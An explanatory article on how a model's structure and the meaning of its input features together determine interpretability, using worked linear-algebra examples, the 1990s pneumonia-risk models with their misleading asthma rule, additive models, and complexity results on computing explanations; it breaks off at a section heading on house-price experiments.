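# How a model's structure and the meaning of its input features determine whether people can understand it

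## What structure and features each contribute to interpretability

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. A model is a formula or procedure with adjustable numbers that a training program sets by fitting them to past cases, such as patients who did or did not fall ill, or card payments that were or were not fraudulent. Hospitals, lenders and courts use models' predictions in decisions about people. Even when a model has a good record of accuracy, a doctor who has to act on a prediction, or a loan applicant whom it counts against, may want to know what it is based on.

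Understanding a model requires knowing what its inputs mean as well as following its structure, the form of the computation that turns those inputs into a prediction. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, and someone can follow every step of that addition without knowing what the numbers stand for. A popular rule of thumb classifies linear models as interpretable and neural networks, which send their inputs through layers of intermediate calculation, as black boxes, but this classification is based only on structure.

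### Reading a single weight

A feature is a variable that a model computes with. Raw features, such as a heart rate or the brightness of a pixel, enter the model much as they were measured or recorded. An engineered feature, such as the average size of a customer's last ten payments, is calculated from raw data by a rule that people or a program chose before training. A learned feature is one that the model constructs during training. Any of these has natural meaning if it corresponds to a concept its intended reader already has. Natural meaning therefore depends on the reader. For example, diastolic blood pressure has natural meaning for a nurse but perhaps not for the patient.

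A linear model with n features computes the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c

where the x's are the features, the w's are weights that training has set, and c is a constant. (Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, puts this score through a fixed S-shaped curve to get a probability.) Raise x₁ by one unit, leave the other features alone, and the score moves by w₁, whatever values the others have. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts linear models as interpretable on this ground, provided that they have few features and that people understand each one: feature i contributes exactly wᵢxᵢ to the total.

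A neural network puts at least one layer of learned features between the inputs and the sum. Each unit of that layer, or neuron, computes

hₖ(x) = g(vₖ·x + bₖ)

The term vₖ·x is a weighted sum of all the inputs, bₖ is a constant called the bias, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, g(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The output is w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + c. Deeper networks repeat the middle step, which computes the hₖ, several times.

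A single weight inside a network does not show how much its input affects the output. Suppose a neuron with one input, x, contributes 2·max(0, 3x − 1) to the score. The inner weight is 3, but changing x has no effect below x = 1/3, and above that point the score rises by 6 for each unit of x because the outer weight doubles the effect. The same function can also be written as 200·max(0, 0.03x − 0.01), with an inner weight a hundred times smaller. As Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) explain in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reordering the neurons in a layer. In some networks, two neurons in successive layers are never active on the same input, and the weight between them can usually change without affecting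 the output.

Weights in a linear model also depend on units. If height is recorded in centimetres instead of metres, its weight becomes a hundred times smaller. The reader can correct for this because someone chose the unit and wrote it down, whereas nothing outside a network fixes the unit of a hidden neuron.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Researchers had called models interpretable for years without agreeing on a definition. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a prediction after training and need not describe the model's computation. It also divides transparency into three kinds.

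Simulatability means that a person can take the whole model's inputs and parameters and step through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. People may disagree about what time is reasonable, but Lipton points out that human capacity is limited enough for the disagreement to span only a few orders of magnitude. A large decision tree may have thousands of nodes even though each prediction follows a short path from top to bottom, so a person might easily work out a single prediction without understanding the whole tree.

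A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Because each input has to make sense on its own, a model with anonymous or highly engineered features is not decomposable, even if it is short.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error that training minimises and can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Lipton wrote that deep learning offered no such guarantee and that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

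Under these definitions, the rule of thumb is only partly right. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when the features are heavily engineered. A compact network could be easier to work through than a linear model with a hundred thousand terms. Lipton also saw a trade-off in practice. Networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something, while linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to reach similar accuracy, as in an experiment on intensive-care records that Lipton cites. That is an empirical claim, and it won't hold for every kind of data. Meaningful inputs are only a starting point for explaining a network, because everything between input and output still needs explaining.

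Even with a few well-understood features, a weight can mislead. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a town has 1,000 old and 1,000 young residents, and that 800 of the old and 200 of the young get vaccinated. The vaccine takes four percentage points off everybody's risk, from 18 to 14 for the old and from 6 to 2 for the young. A linear model that has both features recovers this exactly, in percentage points:

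risk = 6 + 12·old + (−4)·vaccinated

Take age out of the model. The vaccinated are now mostly old people, with 116 cases of flu per thousand, against 84 per thousand among the unvaccinated, and the best fit becomes

risk = 8.4 + 3.2·vaccinated

Both formulas describe the town correctly. A reader who read the second weight as the vaccine's effect would conclude that the vaccine gives people flu.

KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an earlier post by Lipton, gives a milder example. Sugar intake should get a positive weight in a model of diabetes, but if blood glucose is also a feature, training shifts weight to it because it is a much better predictor. So a feature's weight in a sum, read alone, shows only exactly how much that feature moves the model's score, and what the weight implies about the world depends on the other features in the model.

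### One score in two sets of variables

The meaning of the flu model changed when a feature went missing. Researchers can also change only the variables while keeping every prediction identical, which completely isolates the contribution of the features.

Suppose a lender scores the risk of default as 3a + b, where a is the number of payments an applicant has missed this year and b is the number of new loans the applicant has asked for. People who know lending can question whether a missed payment should count three times as much as a loan request, or whether requests should count at all.

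Define two new features, u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Solving for the old ones gives a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and substitution gives

3a + b = (3u + 3v + u − v)/√2 = (4u + 2v)/√2 ≈ 2.83u + 1.41v

For an applicant with a = 2 and b = 1, the original formula gives 3·2 + 1 = 7. The new features are u ≈ 2.12 and v ≈ 0.71, and the new formula gives 2.83·2.12 + 1.41·0.71 ≈ 7. The two formulas are the same function, so they give the same result for every applicant.

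The weight 2.83 is the rise in the score when u goes up by one and v stays the same, which requires missed payments and loan requests to each go up by 0.71. A person can't miss 0.71 of a payment, and no lender thinks about applicants in this way. The contributions of u and v to the score are also hard to interpret. An applicant with one missed payment and two loan requests scores 5. In the original formula, the missed payment contributes 3 and the requests contribute 2. In the new one, u contributes 6 and v contributes −1, although nothing in the applicant's record lowers the risk.

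In Lipton's terms, simulatability has survived, since the work is still two multiplications and an addition. Algorithmic transparency has survived too: an ordinary least-squares fit has a unique solution in either set of variables and makes the same predictions. Only decomposability has gone. (Simulatability is not always so safe. If the lender dropped loan requests and used 3a alone, the same change of variables would turn a model with one feature into 2.12u + 2.12v, a model with two. How many features a function needs is partly a fact about the variables in which someone chose to write it.)

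Only a reader who has the definitions of u and v can translate back. This takes one line with two features, but it takes a computer with dozens.

### Components without names

Features like u and v arise in principal component analysis, a standard technique for condensing data. It rotates the coordinate axes so that the first new axis follows the direction in which the data vary most, the next follows the greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. For two correlated features with the same spread, the components are always the scaled sum and difference. In *A simple principal component analysis example*, Russell (2011) calculates the components of two seismic measurements, X and Y, taken at three points. The component with the most variation is (X − Y)/√2, the other is (X + Y)/√2, and the original measurements can be recovered exactly from the two components.

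Statisticians like principal components because they are uncorrelated and because the first few often carry most of the variation, so the rest can be dropped. But *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (2014) notes that the original dimensions commonly have some physical explanation, while an ordinary component mixes all of them and is hard to interpret. Its remedy is to set most of the mixing coefficients to zero, so that each component combines only a few of the original dimensions.

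In one well-known dataset, most of the features were made unreadable on purpose. The payments company Worldline and a machine learning group at the Université libre de Bruxelles released data on 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. According to the description on OpenML (2020), a public repository, the group could not provide the original features because of confidentiality. Users instead get 28 principal components, labelled V1 to V28, and two original features: the payment amount and the number of seconds since the first payment in the file. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) still uses the dataset as a benchmark.

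Kulatilleke (2022), in *Credit card fraud detection*, trained a wide range of models on these components. The reported measures include the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent with the share of frauds that the model caught. A perfect detector scores 1. A linear support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier) scored 0.79, a decision tree 0.76, logistic regression 0.70 and a small neural network 0.64. The test data contained only about a hundred frauds, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the simple structures were at a disadvantage. The scores also have no bearing on how well people can understand the models. Kulatilleke's survey of methods repeats the usual view that a decision tree is easy to understand, but on this dataset a branch of the tree can only test whether a component such as V14 is below some number.

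Even the payment amount, which kept its name, is harder to interpret than it looks. A weight on it would give the change in the score for each extra euro while V1 to V28 stay fixed. As in the flu example, the weight's meaning depends on the other features, but here nobody outside the group that released the data can say what those features are.

Kulatilleke also converted a second dataset, with 23 raw features of credit card customers in Taiwan, into 23 principal components to match the first dataset. A full set of components keeps all the information in the original features, and feature names don't affect the calculations. An unpenalised linear model would therefore predict exactly as well from the components as from the original features, but people would find it harder to understand.

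### Every such network ends in a linear model

The change of variables turned a readable linear model into an unreadable one. A similar piece of algebra turns a neural network into a linear model. Write h(x) for the list of values that the neurons in the last hidden layer produce from the input x. If the output layer is linear, as it is in the ordinary designs, the whole network is

f(x) = w·h(x) + c

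which is the formula for a linear model with h(x) in place of x. The University of Edinburgh's *Neural networks introduction*, a set of course notes, presents networks in just this way, as linear models in which training also fits some of the feature transformations. It works in the other direction as well. The curve 5 + 2x − 3x² is not linear in x, but it is linear in the two features x and x², and analysts fit such curves with ordinary linear regression every day. "Linear" always means linear in some chosen features, and a claim that a model is linear is incomplete until it includes which ones.

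People who recommend linear models for their clarity assume features they can understand, so the clarity they have in mind depends on the features as well as the sum. They are not thinking of a linear model whose inputs are h(x). The Edinburgh notes explain that hidden units got their name because they correspond to nothing anyone observes in the data.

Researchers can test whether learned features nevertheless have meanings. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found no difference between individual neurons in the upper layers and random mixtures of them, and suggested that the meaning resides in the space as a whole. If so, it would make no difference inside a network whether the features were a and b or u and v. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tested this with a large collection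 of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, covering colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. They took the places in the images where a neuron responded most strongly and measured how much these overlapped with each labelled concept. A neuron counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the two areas combined. This threshold is lenient, but they report that the comparisons come out much the same at other thresholds. Then they rotated the layer at random, mixing its neurons much as u and v mix a and b. The rotated layer could separate the images just as well, but it matched human concepts less closely. Training had apparently produced axes that are closer to human concepts than random axes would be. The method can find only concepts that are labelled in the collection, so it misses neurons whose meaning is not on the list.

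Even if the last-layer features are meaningful, there may be too many of them to understand. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) examined an image classifier whose last layer has 2,048 features. The standard output layer uses all of them for each of a thousand kinds of object. They kept the features and refitted the output layer with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero. About 20 features for each kind of object were enough for a usable model, and in their main comparison accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

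They then tested whether people could understand the result. Paid annotators saw pictures illustrating five of the features that the model used for a type of object, along with their weights, but were not told what the object was. They had to pick which of three photographs the model would rate highest. They chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse output layer and 36% with the standard one, where guessing would give 33%. Both output layers are linear and draw on the same learned features, so neither linearity nor the available features can explain the gap. Five features represent a sparse layer that uses 20 much better than a standard one that uses 2,048. Still, choosing correctly 63% of the time from three options falls far short of being able to simulate the model, and the annotators needed pictures to make any sense of the features.

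### Four combinations

Structure and features can therefore vary separately, which gives four kinds of case.

| | Features the reader understands | Features the reader does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple structure** | A short sum of named quantities, such as 3a + b for missed payments and loan requests | Logistic regression or a small decision tree on V1 to V28 |
| **Complex structure** | A deep network on named measurements | A deep network on V1 to V28 |

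People who call linear models interpretable usually mean those with meaningful features (the top left cell), and careful authors say so. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, describes sparsity, the use of few features or rules, as a common measure of interpretability for tables of data "where the features are meaningful". A reader can check the arithmetic of such a model and can also object to the model itself, for instance because a weight has the wrong sign or a feature should not be included.

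In the top right cell, where a simple model uses meaningless features, people can check the computation but can't tell whether it makes sense. An auditor with the weights for V1 to V28 could recompute every fraud score by hand and still miss a mistake that a bank clerk would spot at once in the original columns. In the bottom left cell, where a complex model uses meaningful features, no one can follow the computation, but a reader can change one named input, see how the prediction changes, and judge whether that change makes sense, at least around that particular case. With a complex model on meaningless features, people can do little except measure how often it is right.

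In a post for KDnuggets, Lipton asked whether practitioners face a choice between simple models with uninterpretable features (top right cell) and uninterpretable models with simple features (bottom left). No general argument settles this, because the answer depends on how much accuracy a simple model with simple features (top left) would lose on the data at hand, and on whether the reader needs to verify a calculation or recognise a bad reason. Real models also rarely fit neatly into one cell, because a sum can have 20 terms or 2,000, and a feature can be familiar to the engineer who built it but opaque to an applicant it helps to reject.

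## Pneumonia risk: the same named features in models of different structure

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained rule-based models, logistic regression, neural networks and several other kinds of model on the same records of pneumonia patients. Nearly all the features were concepts doctors already use, such as age, temperature and asthma, so the models differed mainly in structure. The aim was to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat low-risk patients at home, which is much cheaper and also safer for them.

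*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the larger of the project's two datasets, the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 of more than 250 features for their known or suspected link to death from pneumonia. The team fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model picked out a given share of patients as likely survivors, and its error rate was the proportion of those patients who died. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other for shares between 10% and 60%.

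The smaller dataset had 2,287 patients and 196 features. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to compare eleven models at predicting death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care, and a neural network did best. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which looks back on the project, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. This must be the smaller dataset, because the paper reports a gap of only about 0.02 on the larger one.

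Some of the gap may come from things other than structure. The winning network also used two new training techniques, predicting related outcomes alongside the main one and optimising a measure tied directly to the AUC. The linear model it was compared with, a logistic regression that Cooper and colleagues fitted to this dataset, used 102 variables, so it was not especially simple.

### The asthma rule

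One program in the project produced readable rules. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced an unexpected rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the doctors about it, they said the pattern was probably real, even though they regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek care early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. This works so well that asthmatics in the records died less often than other pneumonia patients.

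The rule matched the data, but it was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients without asthma die, 5% of asthmatics die when they get immediate intensive care, and 25% of asthmatics would die at home. The records contain only the 5% rate for asthmatics, so a model fitted to the records ranks asthmatics as the safer group. If a hospital follows the model and sends them home, their death rate rises from 5% to 25%. The rule misleads because the model omits the treatment each patient received, just as the weight on vaccination misled in the earlier flu example because that model omitted age.

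The problem extends beyond asthma. Everyone in the larger dataset was in hospital, so no model trained on it, whatever its structure, could learn how patients fare at home. The asthma rule is still useful for other purposes. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under the care patients actually get would forecast better with the rule than without it.

The doctors' explanation is plausible but uncertain. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, but in Caruana's later account the doctors said only that hospitals probably admitted them at once, possibly to intensive care. Neither account mentions a check against treatment records. The danger for triage would be much the same if early treatment on an ordinary ward had accounted for most of the benefit.

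The team decided not to use the neural network on patients and went ahead with readable models only. They reasoned that if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the more accurate network must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women also get aggressive treatment, so a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

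This is a good argument, although it overstates how hard the network was to inspect. Because the inputs had names, the team could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes" in every record, seen how the predictions changed, and done the same kind of test for all 46 features. This works well for finding the average effect of one feature but poorly for finding effects that depend on a combination. An effect of pregnancy would have depended on a combination, because pregnancy is not one of the 46 features and a network could have picked it up only through something like age and gender together.

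Rejecting the network also meant giving up some accuracy. Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in accuracy matter for a disease as common as pneumonia, and they cited estimates that inpatient care costs 18 to 28 times as much as outpatient care.

### Curves instead of weights

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a different structure, an additive model. It replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

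g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a function of one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a function of two, so a doctor can view the first kind as a curve and the second as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

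Training builds the curves from many small decision trees. It fits the single-feature curves first, then searches the remaining error for useful pairs of features. Tests on held-out data supported keeping 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so the constant alone reproduces the overall death rate of 10.86%, and removing a term doesn't bias the predictions overall.

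Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, enough to raise an otherwise average patient's risk of death from 11% to about 25%. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. As in a linear model, age's contribution doesn't depend on the patient's other features, except where age also appears in one of the pairs.

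The AUC table compares these models with random forests and LogitBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to read. It covers two problems, pneumonia risk and hospital readmission.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
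| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The comparison does not include a neural network, but a lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would make the 1990s network about as accurate as the additive model. On these data, then, people could have used a readable model without losing accuracy.

Part of the additive model's lead over logistic regression comes from the features. Logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had defined by hand, such as ages 18–39, 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues gave the same ranges to the additive model with pairs, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its 0.014 lead. The ranges were clinically meaningful and easy to read, but they left out information that the model's curves could use.

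### Editing the asthma term

The asthma pattern was still there, in a graph near the top of the list that showed lower risk for asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues propose either removing the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

Removing a term after training is different from deleting the asthma column and training again. Caruana warns that deleting such variables from the data does not solve the problem, probably because removing a feature shifts the curves of features correlated with it. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are both among the 46 features, and either could take over some of asthma's apparent benefit, which would then be much harder to spot.

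Asthma enters the model twice, which complicates editing its graph. It has its own term, and the 1997 variable list includes it among the ten conditions counted in another feature, the number of diseases a patient has. For someone with no other illness, asthma lowers the predicted risk through its own term and raises it through the count, since the curve for the number of diseases is lowest at zero. An expert who redraws the asthma graph has to account for both terms and choose how high to draw it. The records can't determine the right height because all the asthmatics in them were treated.

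In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before anyone edits the terms. (Caruana's 2017 account lists heart disease instead of lung disease.) The rule program had not found these patterns in the 1990s. A readable model can show only the patterns it learned in training, and the more accurate readable model showed more of them.

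The chest-pain term shows how much such an explanation depends on the feature's name. The corresponding entry in the 1997 list is "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself often causes. A "history of chest pain" instead suggests a patient with heart trouble who already sees doctors regularly. If the column records a symptom of the present illness, regular care is a much weaker explanation for the lower risk, and some other reason becomes more likely.

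In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) argues that a transparent model shows how its predictions use correlations, but that predicting what would happen under a different decision also requires a causal model. Zapata Gonzalez proposes drawing a graph of which variables cause which, then fitting a readable model for each variable from its direct causes. For pneumonia, the graph would have an arrow from asthma to treatment and another from treatment to survival, which would at least make the missing variable obvious. But the graph depends on human judgement that no one can fully confirm, and it would not supply the missing records of patients treated at home.

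### A heart rate of zero

Some features did not mean what their familiar names suggested. In the heart-rate graph, risk was high at very low and very high heart rates and did not vary between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients in that range and listed a heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients.

The 1997 study explains why in a footnote to its list of variables. The database stored a zero both for values in the normal range and for values missing from the medical record, and it counted any heart rate up to 124 as normal. The "heart rate" feature therefore means something like "heart rate, if someone recorded it as abnormal". This coding still came as a surprise in 2015, even though Caruana was an author of both papers.

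A linear model would have hidden this. Patients with a zero had lower risk than patients with any other value, so a single weight on the raw number would have been positive. Doctors expect a faster heart to mean more danger, so nobody would have looked further. Here a more complex structure made the defect in the feature's coding easier to see, because the curve was not restricted to a straight line.

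Blood urea nitrogen (BUN), a measure of kidney function, has the same coding. Most patients are recorded with a BUN of 0, and the model gives them a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. But according to the footnote, the zeros also include patients who had the test and got a normal result, so the graph can't separate the two groups. Caruana and colleagues also observe that levels below 30 look safe, which agrees with medical knowledge. But the database counted everything up to 29 as normal. If it did so consistently, the only patients below 30 on the curve are those recorded as 0.

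### Four thousand terms

In the readmission study, Caruana and colleagues applied the method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained the model on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823. Each patient had 3,956 features, drawn from laboratory results, doctors' notes and earlier stays, and the finished model had 4,456 terms. It was about as accurate as LogitBoost. They call the model "surprisingly intelligible", and write that people can fully understand its predictions both for single patients and at the level of the whole model.

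The claim about the whole model doesn't hold up. Caruana and colleagues do not examine the full model themselves, and they concede that experts cannot look carefully at every term once there are very many. At one minute per graph, 4,456 terms would take 74 hours. The discovery of the asthma, chest-pain and lung-disease terms depended on someone looking through a list of 56. Sorting the terms by importance helps, but a pattern that endangers a small group of patients may rank low on most measures. (One of the measures they suggest, the largest contribution that a term makes for any patient, would do better here.)

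The claim is stronger for single patients, because a program can sort the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk. The paper shows the top six terms for each of three patients. Patient 1 has a predicted readmission probability of 93%. This patient's top six terms are four counts of inpatient stays (ever, and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months) and two drugs, and together they add 1.49 to the log odds.

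Those six terms account for less than a third of the gap between patient 1's predicted risk and the average. The average readmission rate of 8.91% corresponds to log odds of −2.32, and patient 1's 93.26% corresponds to 2.63, a difference of 4.95. Starting from the average, the six terms alone would give patient 1 a probability of about 30%. None of the other terms can be larger than the sixth, which adds 0.19, so it takes at least 19 more to reach 93.26%. Similarly, patient 2's top six terms, all drugs, contribute 1.54 out of 4.86. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction and estimate that the relevant terms for a patient often number fewer than 100. An expert could read through that many, but hardly during a ward round.

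Some of the features are also hard to interpret. The four counts of inpatient stays overlap, so one admission last month raises all of them, and no single graph shows its full effect. The graph for endometrial carcinoma runs from 0 to 35, which can't be a number of cancers, so the feature must count something else, perhaps mentions in the notes. For patient 3, the paper explains the feature "malignant adenomatous neoplasm" as a benign abdominal tumour, although "malignant" means the opposite of benign. Either the name or the explanation is wrong, and the graph doesn't show which.

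Some terms are still very informative. A few recent outpatient visits raise the risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Many patients who visit that often are on dialysis and come in once or twice a week, so they already get regular care as outpatients. A straight line could not have shown both effects, and a doctor can work out the reason for them from the curve.

### The cost of computing an explanation

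The pneumonia project compared particular models on particular data. Theorists have asked more generally how the computation needed to explain a prediction depends on the model's structure when the features stay fixed. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output: perceptrons, which are linear models that answer yes if their score is at least zero; decision trees (strictly, a slightly more general kind of diagram); and neural networks with ReLU neurons.

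They studied questions someone might ask about one decision. What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip it? What is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee it, whatever the rest are?

Take an invented perceptron for pneumonia:

score = 3·confused + 2·low blood pressure + 2·fast breathing + 1·over 65 − 3

A patient with the first three signs who is under 65 scores 4, so the model recommends admission. Flipping the inputs in order of how much they support admission finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. Removing confusion lowers the score to 1, which still means admission, and removing low blood pressure as well lowers it to −1, so the smallest change is two inputs. Holding the strongest inputs fixed and setting all the others to the values least favorable to admission finds the smallest sufficient set. Confusion alone gives 3 − 3 = 0, which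 is just enough for admission, so it is sufficient by itself even though removing it would not change the decision.

Sorting works for a sum because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. In a neural network, an input's effect can depend on all the others, so the best set may leave out the inputs that matter most individually. With 46 yes-or-no features, there are about 70 trillion possible sets. A better search can often skip most of them, but probably not always. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and max(0, 1 − x) swaps 0 and 1. Networks of such neurons can encode any logical puzzle, so a method that could quickly explain every network could also quickly solve every puzzle.

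In the table, "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer fast, but no known method finds one fast in every case, and most researchers believe no such method exists. The same is true of coNP-complete problems, except that the computer can check a counterexample fast rather than a proposed answer. For Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, even checking a proposed answer is hard. #P-complete problems ask for the number of solutions, and researchers believe they are harder still.

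| Question about a decision | Perceptron | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips it | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that suffices | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this given set suffice? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

This gives the rule of thumb about linear models and networks some mathematical support, with odd exceptions. The smallest sufficient set is hard to find even for a decision tree. The features on a patient's path through the tree are always sufficient, but a smaller set that spans several paths may be sufficient too. Exact counting is hard for perceptrons, but a good approximation can be computed quickly for them and, under standard assumptions, cannot be for networks. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under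 a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for much deeper networks, such as those with 36 layers instead of 6.

These are worst-case results, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. Computing time is different from a person's understanding, which experiments on house prices have tested directly.

### Additive models between the extremes

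Additive models fall between perceptrons and neural networks, and their position depends on the inputs. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, analysed models with one curve per feature and no terms for pairs of features. If a program can find the highest and lowest points of each curve, it can sort the features and proceed as with a perceptron. Finding these points is easy when each feature takes only a few values, because the program can try them all. It is also easy when the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces. If the curves are small neural networks over continuous inputs, finding the lowest point may be hard. Finding the smallest change is then NP-complete, as it is for an ordinary network, and additivity only makes it easier to find the smallest sufficient set.

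One practical suggestion from this work is to divide continuous features into ranges, so that each feature has only a few values. In the pneumonia study, using the experts' ranges lowered AUC by about 0.01, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy might be lost in exchange for explanations that are easier to produce.

A worst case need not be typical, and the network behind each curve has only one input. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) used programs that prove bounds on a network's output to narrow down how far each curve could push the decision towards flipping. They then sorted the features by this amount and found the smallest sufficient set by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. They also warn against judging a curve from sampled points, the usual way to draw one, because the samples can miss a narrow dip that is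 deep enough to reverse a decision.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of features becomes hard again when a model's terms combine features. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem is already as hard as for unrestricted networks when the number of features per term is limited to a certain fixed number. It becomes manageable again if the combinations split the features into small separate groups. On the HELOC credit data, their method for such models found explanations that used 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for two simpler searches. It took about 12 minutes per explanation.

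The pneumonia model's features do not split as neatly into separate groups. The pairs that Caruana and colleagues display include age with respiration rate, age with cancer, respiration rate with BUN, BUN with glucose, and BUN with sodium. These five pairs connect six features into one group. In a test on bicycle rentals, Refaeli and colleagues limited the groups to four features when they used pairs, and found the computation much harder with groups of up to six and terms that combined four features. The overview *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that for many other combinations of model and explanation, it is still unknown how much computation is needed.

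### What the theorems assume about features

None of these results depends on what the features mean, so each proof would still hold if numbers replaced the input names. Bassan and Elboher's team illustrate their method on the HELOC data with "feature 1", "feature 15" and "feature 18". The theory and some of the more general work on readable models both assume that readers know what such features stand for. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) formally define several families of readable models in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, and remark that "in most cases, dimensions have a clear, well-defined interpretation".

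The basic definitions also let every feature vary independently of the others. A search for the smallest change to a pneumonia patient's record could remove asthma without changing the number of diseases, which is impossible unless another disease replaces it. It could also make the patient twenty years younger, which doesn't help anyone decide on treatment. The two 2026 papers mostly consider only small changes from the actual patient's values, which rules out such a large change in age. But comparing the size of a change in temperature with the size of a change in BUN requires someone to choose the scales.

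A proof also does not show whether a feature's coding is misleading. A program might correctly prove that a heart rate of 0 and a BUN of 0 are sufficient for a low-risk prediction, but a doctor who did not know the coding would take the heart rate of 0 to mean that the patient was dead.

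## House-price experiments: what readers can do with a transparent model

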